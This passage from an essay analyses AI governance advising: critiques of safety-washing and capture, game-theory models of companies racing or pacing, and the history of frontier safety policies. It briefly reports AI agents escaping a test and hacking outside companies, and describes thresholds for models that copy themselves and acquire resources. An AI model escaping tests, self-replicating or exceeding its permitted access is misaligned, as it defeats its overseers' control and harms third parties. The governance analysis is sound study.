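2. Cautious developers, who hold themselves to higher safety standards, move more slowly than reckless ones.
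3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, only the cautious developers adopt new safety standards.

More good advice would then make it more likely that a reckless developer ends up in front. This is a serious concern for governance advisers, because requiring an extra approval before each launch directly delays it, whereas a better technical method might not. The argument fails if good practices spread to reckless developers, as Karnofsky hopes, or if caution helps a company attract enough staff and customers to make up for the delays. Anthropic's position at the frontier is some evidence that caution can help in this way, but one company's success doesn't settle it. Advisers could check the fourth premise by recording which developers adopt each practice and how long they take.

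### Safety-washing, and danger as a sales pitch

Safety-washing is using the appearance of safety work to gain trust without reducing risk. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* describes it as easy, performative gestures. An adviser can unintentionally supply the material for these gestures, such as a respected name or an impressive policy document. The public then trusts the company more than it should and asks less of its politicians. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* warns that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules in this way. By this argument, a company that takes half of an adviser's suggestions could be more dangerous than one that takes none, because the public could more easily see that the second company was careless.

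On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for several layers of control, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, both of which governance advisers had recommended for years. But according to Basu, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord a start.

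This looks like what the objection predicts, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the accord. Trump had already rejected calls to slow AI down, so the alternative may have been nothing. The states offer a more encouraging example. California passed SB 53, although it should have been slow to regulate if voluntary promises weakened the demand for law, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

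A more cynical view is that the talk of danger is marketing. A company that warns its product could end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful, and advisers who repeat the warning help to sell it. Romero notes that some readers took Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing as a ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Chinese state media also offered a commercial explanation, in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

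Romero himself thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. Marketing may explain how often a chief executive mentions the risk, but it can't explain why critics like Soares and Amadori believe in it. They have no AI model to sell, want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and describe the danger in stronger terms than the companies do.

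### Critics who join the companies

Capture means that advisers or overseers come to serve the interests of the company they advise or oversee. It can happen without bribery. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to criticise it in detail, and developers hire or consult many of them. Those people then depend on the company for pay or access, and learn which remarks cause trouble. The 2024 essay on corporate labs predicts that governance staff will practise "anticipatory obedience", avoiding conflict with an employer before anyone asks them to. The public then hears less criticism and mistakes the silence for approval. Disputes over who pays outside evaluators, and what companies may redact from their reports, come from the same worry.

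*Akash's Shortform* praises people who criticised developers openly when silence or vague praise would have served them better. They include Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both worked at OpenAI, so hiring a critic doesn't always silence them. People took their criticism seriously because they had seen the company from inside. More than a thousand employees also signed the July 2026 letter, a public warning about their own industry. But Soares complained that its wording was too soft, so employment may weaken criticism more often than it suppresses it.

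One could test for capture by comparing what advisers said about a company before they joined, while they were advising it, and after they left. The worry about capture would be much weaker if their tone hardly changed, and stronger if they suddenly became more candid when they left.

### Rules that suit the companies

Lawmakers have copied frontier safety policies. The 2024 essay argues that this is dangerous, though admirers of the policies welcome it. It argues that a legislature that starts from a company's own document starts from duties the company can meet or evade, and perhaps from duties that burden smaller competitors more. Governance experts make this worse, according to the essay, because politicians treat them as impartial and examine their proposals less closely than they would an oil company's. The essay concludes that the resulting law is weaker, or more favorable to incumbents,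 than one lawmakers would have written from scratch.

People with very different politics share this suspicion. In May 2026, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accused Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify regulations that would cement its market dominance.

The argument holds only if lawmakers could have written something better on their own. They may have lacked the expertise or the votes, and in that case an imperfect law based on company policies was better than no law. Companies should also support a rule they designed for their own benefit, so a law that borrowed from their policies but that they opposed would be a counterexample. Advisers can reduce the danger by publishing the advice they give a company, so that smaller rivals and legislators can use it.

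### Private answers to public questions

Decisions about how fast to develop AI and how much risk to accept affect everyone. If people ought to have a say in decisions that affect them, a handful of executives shouldn't make these, even with excellent advice. Good advisers may even help keep this arrangement in place by making it tolerable. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* says that neither one self-interested company nor a hand-picked group of them can be trusted to get this right, and calls for public engagement and government oversight. OpenAI's old board was supposed to serve humanity, which City Journal took to mean "no one in particular", and a board of that kind is no substitute for voters.

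Some people inside the companies agree. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he wanted democratic processes rather than individual developers to decide the pace of progress.

Jade Leung took the opposite side in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019). She said people look to states because states have legitimate authority, can pass laws and are supposed to provide public goods. But she thought states were poorly equipped to govern AI, and that companies were better placed to solve the collective problems and had the incentives to do so. The events at OpenAI have made her claim about incentives harder to believe. Even if companies are more competent, that doesn't give them the right to decide for everyone else.

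Evidence could show that advising companies doesn't interfere with the public's ability to decide, but no evidence about results could refute the principle that the public should decide. The first step Wolfe proposed was more openness about how developers train and use their models internally, because voters and legislators can't decide about things they don't know. An adviser who persuades a company to publish such information makes democratic control easier, while one who helps it settle those questions in private makes democratic control harder.

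### A club that leaves China out

Chinese officials and state media object that American plans for AI safety shut China out. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked developers in democracies to coordinate first and China to join later, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan remarked that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, said the real purpose was to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", and that cutting China off would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

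Part of this is a claim about motives, which outsiders can't easily check. The rest is an argument that could be sound whatever Amodei intended:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier that AI can't be safe without them.
2. A group of American companies is drawing up the rules while one of its leaders lobbies to restrict China's access to chips.
3. Chinese developers will therefore see those rules as a weapon and refuse to adopt them.

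If so, an adviser who helps American companies coordinate makes a wider agreement harder to reach. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power.

The Chinese government makes the same complaint about governments. In November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. When asked about it, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries shouldn't form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026).

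Most of these complaints are about chips and alliances. They apply much less to a shared test for dangerous capabilities or a common form for reporting incidents, which American companies could offer to Chinese ones without selling them anything. China has also kept talking. Two weeks after the attacks on Amodei's essay, its foreign ministry called a new AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, while asking for the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The third premise would be much weaker if a Chinese developer adopted a safety standard that began among the American companies. Advisers could make such adoption more likely by keeping export controls out of any safety agreement they help draft, and by asking Chinese researchers to comment before the text is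 final.

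## Why companies that all want more caution may still race

An adviser could persuade every AI company that it is moving too fast and still see none of them slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes its term for this from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, advice achieves little by itself. Advisers can do a good deal more in a stag hunt, where the incentives are slightly different. Which of the two situations the companies are in depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is.

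### Two companies, two choices

Take two equally capable companies, A and B. Each can race to build superintelligence or hold back until it knows how to control it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a simple model of their situation:

- If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0.
- If only one races, it builds superintelligence first. If both race, each has an even chance of being first.
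- The AI that arrives first causes a disaster with some fixed probability, and the disaster hurts both companies equally.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gains and the other company loses the same amount.

In an example with invented numbers, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to each company. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a company that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The table shows all the results, with company A's first in each pair.

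| 5% chance of disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 4.5 by racing and 14 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and lose 4.5, though both would have got 0 if they had both held back.

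Now raise the chance of disaster to 20% and leave everything else alone.

| 20% chance of disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A should still race if B does, because losing 18 is better than losing 26. But if B holds back, A should too, since it would now lose 10 by racing alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but any of them may chase a rabbit instead. There are two stable outcomes, one where both companies are cautious and one where both race, and both companies prefer the first.

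The change from one game to the other comes when the chance of disaster passes a threshold:

Threshold = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

With these numbers, the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. Surprisingly, the formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, which is what people who defend racing mostly talk about. In this model, fear of losing gives a company a reason to race only if its rival is already racing.

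*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion for rival countries. It assumes that each country cares about its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so pausing for safety always leaves a country worse off if the other continues. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, because the formula leaves out any disaster that would ruin both.

### What assurance can and cannot do

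In the second table, A would have to be about 44% sure that B will hold back before it did the same. At that point, the risk of holding back alone balances the benefit of both holding back. An adviser can help a company reach that level of confidence, for instance by arranging for outsiders to check what each company is training. Once both companies are confident enough, neither gains by cheating, so a promise between them needs little enforcement.

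In the first table, even if an adviser proves to A that B is holding back, A does best by racing and collecting 5. A will hold back only if someone changes the payoffs. A fine of more than 5 for racing would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 9.5 would make it best to hold back even against a rival that raced. Advisers can only recommend that companies agree on penalties among themselves, if competition law allows it, or that governments impose them.

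There are two ways around this. The first is repetition. Companies release model after model, so A can hold back for now and threaten to resume racing if B cheats. B may then decide that a short lead isn't worth restarting the race. This works only if A would notice the cheating while it could still catch up. If one breakthrough could put a company permanently ahead, its rival would have no later chance to punish it.

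The other is to change what the companies believe. The two tables differ only in the chance of disaster. Nobody knows the real figure, so the companies act on their own estimates. An adviser who convinces both companies that the risk is 20% rather than 5% has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any law or fine. Convincing only one of them isn't enough. If B still believes 5%, B will race, and A, knowing this, will race too, however worried it is.

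### How much safety a company gives up

Real companies don't simply race or hold back. They decide how many tests to skip and how long to delay a launch. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a choice about how much safety to sacrifice:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
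3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

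The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose that one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth e to the team if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so it gains εse/μ. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. It wins one time in n, so the price is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

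s = μ / (e × n), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
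| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every row, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

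Lower enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Merging also reduces the number of teams, but it gives fewer people control of a technology that matters to everyone.

The strangest result is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether it needs to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will probably lose if it is cautious. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to give up safety to stay ahead. Taken literally, this result implies that an adviser who persuades developers to publish detailed measurements of their models' capabilities may be doing harm.

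There is good reason not to take this model literally. Its teams choose once and never respond to one another, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. They also learn nothing about the rival's precautions, which companies in a stag hunt need to know.

### When companies can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a company's top speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt.

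In this model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can build a lead in secret, its rival responds too late, so the company gains more by cheating. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 finding. The newer model seems closer to the real industry, where companies react to each other's releases and use their best AI systems internally before anyone else sees them. Advisers probably do more good than harm by making those internal systems visible.

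Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster progress in safety research and greater patience about profits both favour pacing. Technical safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer. But even safety research that almost kept up with the companies' top speed would not rule out a race.

The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they tolerate an alarmingly high risk of one. Suppose the chance of disaster is the same every year, and racing would make both companies' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing would. Both would prefer pacing only if racing carried at least roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. Executives who don't want to die or kill anyone else should accept much less risk.

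People don't always follow such calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants to play a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. Each unsafe choice added to the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

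The researchers had expected players to be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but found no difference. A player's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make players reckless, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two similar analyses. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. The results do suggest that a company's first visible shortcut may matter a lot, because others copy it.

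### Five conditions that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to be careful when they expect others to be careful too. All three authors worked at OpenAI. Each factor corresponds to part of the payoff tables, and an adviser can influence all five, some more than others.

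- **High trust.** The company thinks it likely that its rivals will hold back. An adviser can persuade it to publish how it makes decisions about releases and to admit outside visitors and testers. Openness works best in small steps, with each company revealing a little more after the other has done so, because then neither has much to gain by stopping at any point.
- **Shared upside.** The company gets more out of a world in which everyone is careful. An adviser can find safety problems that several companies would like solved and propose joint research. Companies could also agree to share some of the winner's profits.
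- **Low exposure.** The company loses less if it is careful and its rivals aren't. This is where cheap safeguards help most. An adviser can also suggest promises that lapse if rivals don't match them, so that a cautious company isn't stuck alone for long.
- **Low advantage.** The company gains less by racing while others hold back. Fines, lawsuits and customers who refuse unsafe products all reduce the gain. An adviser can draft a law or explain the danger to large customers, but has to leave the rest to them.
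- **Shared downside.** The company expects a worse result if everyone races. An adviser can't change how dangerous AI is, but can collect evidence of the danger and make sure that every company has seen it.

Advisers have the most influence over trust and evidence of danger, which both affect what companies believe, and the least over how much a company gains by racing while others hold back. Unfortunately, a large gain of this kind is what makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. But evidence of danger also reduces that gain, because a company that expects to cause a disaster has less reason to want to get there first.

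It also helps if the companies know that they agree. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Two worried companies would both race if each believed the other wasn't worried. A public letter or a frank meeting can correct that belief with very little effort.

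Racing to be first doesn't always ruin safety. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies still test their drugs is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive. They also warn that their analysis assumes being first is a real advantage. Companies that come second can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, as the Chinese developers have done, and if that is nearly as profitable, companies have less reason to hurry.

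Most of the paper's caveats concern how simple its framework is. A real company can be careful about some things and careless about others, or it can neglect safety without deciding to. Rivals may not be able to tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. So an adviser who helps write a precise promise that outsiders can check makes cooperation easier, even if the promise is modest.

### Whether racing makes sense even for the racer

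In all these models, a cautious company gains something by racing when its rival races. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that this is true of AI. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a "suicide race", in which everyone dies if anyone builds the AI, so nobody gains by racing, whatever the others do. She points out that people don't need a treaty to keep them from eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If AI were that dangerous, spreading accurate information could be enough to coordinate companies.

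Few people are so pessimistic, so her more interesting example assumes a much lower risk. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and your opponent is putting everything into speed. If you race too, you have a 50% chance of winning. If you work only on safety, you will certainly lose, but half of your safety work will carry over to your opponent's AI. Your opponent would also make somewhat worse use of the AI than you would. In her model you should put all your effort into safety, even though this seems like a situation in which you should race. You give up a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe AI, and in return your opponent's AI gets halfway to being safe.

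The result depends heavily on how much safety work carries over. The payoff tables above leave this out. They also assume that a second racer adds no danger, which may make racing look better than it is. In a 2023 Time essay, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because Bob, who would be less careful, might sprint first, but another sprinter puts more strain on the ice.

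One good reply to Grace is that a rival may ignore your safety research, in which case you would lose the race and gain nothing. Another is that a company's executives don't have the same payoffs as the rest of us. As Grace wrote in the same essay, it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a lot to those who want the money and fame. A reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* added that a person in power might hope superintelligence will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Someone with that hope would value winning very highly and accept a much larger chance of disaster. So racing could be bad for humanity, and for most of a company's own staff, while still being a reasonable gamble for the person who decides.

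Even so, the companies' behaviour doesn't prove that they have good reason to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Their hurry isn't evidence that the horses contain treasure rather than soldiers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a company that speeds up to protect itself partly creates the threat it feared. An adviser may be able to help by asking executives to check what they expect to win and how other companies will respond.

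### Whether the companies want to slow down at all

Karnofsky objects to the whole discussion so far. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the idea of a coordination problem explains "almost nothing" about the difficulty of AI risk. In his view, too many of the people involved have no wish to slow down, because they doubt that the risks are real or perhaps are indifferent to them. He said that someone who fights back against tigers trying to kill them in the wilderness hasn't defected in a prisoner's dilemma.

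He supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone who shares his concern about AI stayed away from the companies that build it. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because others would take the money and many of the staff. Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew. (This is also a convenient thing for an Anthropic employee to believe.)

The two companies in the example would behave differently if both put the chance of disaster at 1% and expected to lose only 5 if the other won. Each could then expect to gain about 1.6 if both raced, compared with 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this situation deadlock. Neither company wants the cautious outcome, so an adviser has nothing to coordinate. The adviser would first have to change the company's view of the risk, or give up on it and look to governments.

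Wiblin, the interviewer, defended the usual picture by suggesting that it may have been accurate around 2019, when a few companies with worried leaders were at the front, and that executives might be more frightened than they admit in public. Karnofsky accepted part of the first point but rejected the second. He said that he had a fair idea of what the main players said in private, and that those who told worried people they wished they could slow down might not mean it. He would be proved wrong, and embarrassed, if it turned out that everyone was secretly wishing for a slowdown, but he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

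Fourteen months later, Musk responded to Amodei's call for pacing with "Dario is right". Altman agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward", as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported. This seems to count against Karnofsky's prediction about Musk. But Musk had also signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, and he went on to build one of the largest developers in the world. He may have wanted a pause and raced because nobody else stopped, or he may never have meant it, and his statements are consistent with both.

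Karnofsky could also have been right in 2025 and wrong a year later. Amodei didn't think a slowdown made much sense in 2023, and says he changed his mind because there is now far more evidence of what AI systems can do and how they fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked outside companies, and Altman told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest. Incidents like this raise the companies' estimates of the danger. If those estimates get high enough, deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma and then a stag hunt.

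In 2025 the main problem was probably that companies were unwilling to slow down, and coordination has probably become a larger part of the problem since. This is more doubtful for Meta, since Zuckerberg didn't sign the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did. It is even more doubtful for the Chinese developers, whose views are harder for outsiders to judge. One capable company that doesn't want to slow down may be enough to keep the others racing.

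### How we could tell

We can't read the payoffs in an executive's head, but the different games predict different behaviour.

| The company's situation | When rivals provably slow down | When a government proposes a limit that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: racing always pays, but shared restraint would be better | It keeps racing | It supports the limit and wants strong penalties |
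| Stag hunt: caution pays if rivals are cautious | It slows down too | It supports the limit and cares most about checking |
| Deadlock: it prefers a race to shared restraint | It keeps racing | It lobbies against the limit |
| Grace's case: caution pays even if rivals race | It has already slowed down | It supports the limit |

Rivals' reactions to a pause would be the best evidence, but the pause has to be long and visible enough for them to react. OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks in 2026, according to The Indian Express. That is probably too short to show whether rivals would have followed or taken advantage.

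Lobbying is easier to observe. A company that praises pacing in public while its lobbyists try to block every binding limit is probably in deadlock. One that opposes a particular bill may simply think it is badly written, so a fairer test is whether the company proposes another limit that would require it to give something up.

A company in a stag hunt also has a reason to let others inspect it, because its rivals will hold back only if they can see that it is holding back too. Altman has accepted Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. If these evaluators could tell rivals when a large training run had started, their presence would be stronger evidence of restraint than any statement about pacing, but a company could welcome them and keep racing if they may report only on the safety of finished models.

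## Do companies adopt outside advice on their own governance?

A company can follow advice on its internal governance without waiting for its rivals. Two pieces of such advice are old enough to trace from proposal to practice. An outside evaluator proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. In 2022, a researcher explained how AI companies could adopt layered risk control, in which several groups check one another's work, and six companies promised a version of it at the White House in September 2026. Companies have clearly ended up close to what advisers recommended, but it is harder to say how much the advice influenced them.

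### How a frontier safety policy works

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It is a good example of the mechanism because one of its thresholds is a number. Anthropic committed itself to roughly this rule:

1. The dangerous capability is surviving without human help, which means that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and keep running.
2. The threshold is a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks that require these skills.
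3. The safeguard is security strong enough that criminals are unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even a government should be able to steal them only at significant expense.

Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model was about to reach the threshold before the security was ready. A model also counted as dangerous if extra training and tools could get it over the threshold for less than 1% of its original training cost, presumably because a thief could afford that much.

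A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for weapons if it substantially increased the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the tripwire is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Neither threshold included a number, so somebody would have to judge what counts as substantial.

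Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it turned on the stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's personal account from February 2026, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial. The rule still worked in one respect, since Anthropic added the safeguards while it was in doubt. Nobody knew where to set a precise threshold, though one might have been easier to enforce.

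### From one evaluator to twelve companies

The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. Karnofsky says he and METR developed the idea in 2023 and pitched it to companies.

METR wanted each policy to answer five questions. Which test results would show that it is unsafe to continue? Which protections does the company need? How will it detect the warning signs in time? Is it prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections quickly? How can other people check that it is doing what it promised? METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

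METR designed the proposal to appeal to people who disagree about AI. People who want a moratorium can support it because the tests should halt development when danger appears, and people who think the danger is far off can support it because the tests won't halt development if they are right. METR also suggested an exit clause that would let a company continue past its limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

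All this made a policy easy to adopt in 2023. When Anthropic announced its policy, it assured customers that it would not change current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. Critics who think companies accept only painless advice could fairly cite this. But it also fits Dafoe's argument for advising early, since Anthropic accepted the rule before it knew which model the rule would affect. By 2026, Anthropic reported that it had put the stricter safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

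OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, shortly after the crisis over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Google DeepMind had published one by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do the same, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, counted twelve companies with a published policy, including Meta, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

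That leaves eight of the twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework, including France's Mistral and the Chinese developers MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. So 40% of the companies did not write the document despite publicly promising governments that they would. Frameworks published from 2026 onwards will be weaker evidence of persuasion, because some laws now require something similar.

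### The case for publishing a rough version

A company that waits until it can write a rigorous policy may wait too long. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, compared AI with nuclear power, where operators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. He argued that AI companies could not do the same because they had no past disasters to count and no dangerous models to study. By the time such models existed, the risk might already be significant. Other industries had taken decades to develop mature risk management.

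Karnofsky's solution was for companies to develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing something basic, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. He advised critics to worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often a company revises its policy and whether the company eventually answers the questions it left open.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that companies' current approaches often lack the systematic methods of other high-risk industries, and they propose bringing those methods into AI. A company could follow both pieces of advice by starting with a rough policy and borrowing better methods for each new draft.

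By Karnofsky's measure, Anthropic has done well. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight revisions of its policy, five of them in 2026. But frequent revision doesn't mean a policy is improving, and the February 2026 revision weakened some of Anthropic's commitments. The comparison with products is also imperfect, because users find a chatbot's faults within hours, while Anthropic took about twenty months to get close enough to its weapons threshold to discover how hard the threshold was to apply.

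Another difficulty is that people take even rough published promises seriously. Anthropic described its first policy as an early iteration, but Karnofsky complained in 2026 that people had treated it as a "sacred cow". He wrote that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected this. His critics have a point too, because a promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient reassures no one. Advisers could avoid some of this trouble by getting companies to state at the start which parts of a policy are experiments.

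### Whether Anthropic would have done it anyway

The evidence that advice influenced Anthropic is unusually good. In its 2023 announcement, the company credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and called the evaluators' expertise instrumental. A company has some reason to exaggerate such influence, since an independent evaluator's involvement makes a policy look more credible. But the policy's content also suggests that ARC Evals shaped it. ARC Evals specialised in testing whether models could acquire resources and copy themselves, and this became one of the two capabilities that triggered Anthropic's stricter safeguards.

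Still, others were pushing Anthropic in the same direction. It had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and it acknowledged that these overlapped substantially with the safeguards it was using when the policy began. It modelled its safety levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. The British government was also asking companies for such policies, and Anthropic agreed in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that these policies were key to managing the risks.

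However, the advisers may have contributed to these pressures. METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties, and pointed to statements on responsible scaling by Anthropic, a British minister and a California state senator. If the same few people had spoken to both the company and the governments, they had more influence than Anthropic's thanks alone would suggest.

Anthropic would probably have published some kind of safety policy within a year or so even without advice from ARC Evals. The advice probably changed the policy's form. Left to itself, the company might have published a list of good practices, with no tests that trigger a pause. The form matters because other developers, and later lawmakers, borrowed from it.

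How far this advice came from outside is also debatable. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, and Christiano was one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both already shared the company's worries about catastrophe. An adviser with an equally good idea but no such connections shouldn't expect the same reception, especially at a company whose leaders don't share those worries.

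Adopting a policy is only useful if it changes what the company does. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to "jailbreaks", or tricks, for getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The researchers could build filters, but engineers had to install them in the product, somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, and partner companies that offered Claude had to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. The policy made the goal public and gave one officer the job of coordinating everyone.

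Karnofsky has a stake in these policies, since he helped to invent them and now works on Anthropic's. But he is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from less glamorous security work. These admissions make his account somewhat more believable. It suggests that the advice had a real effect, though not an entirely good one.

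The causes are harder to separate at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both could copy Anthropic, both faced governments that wanted such policies, and OpenAI had just been through a scandal about its governance. METR's idea reached both companies in any case, but we can't tell how much they would have done if Anthropic had published nothing.

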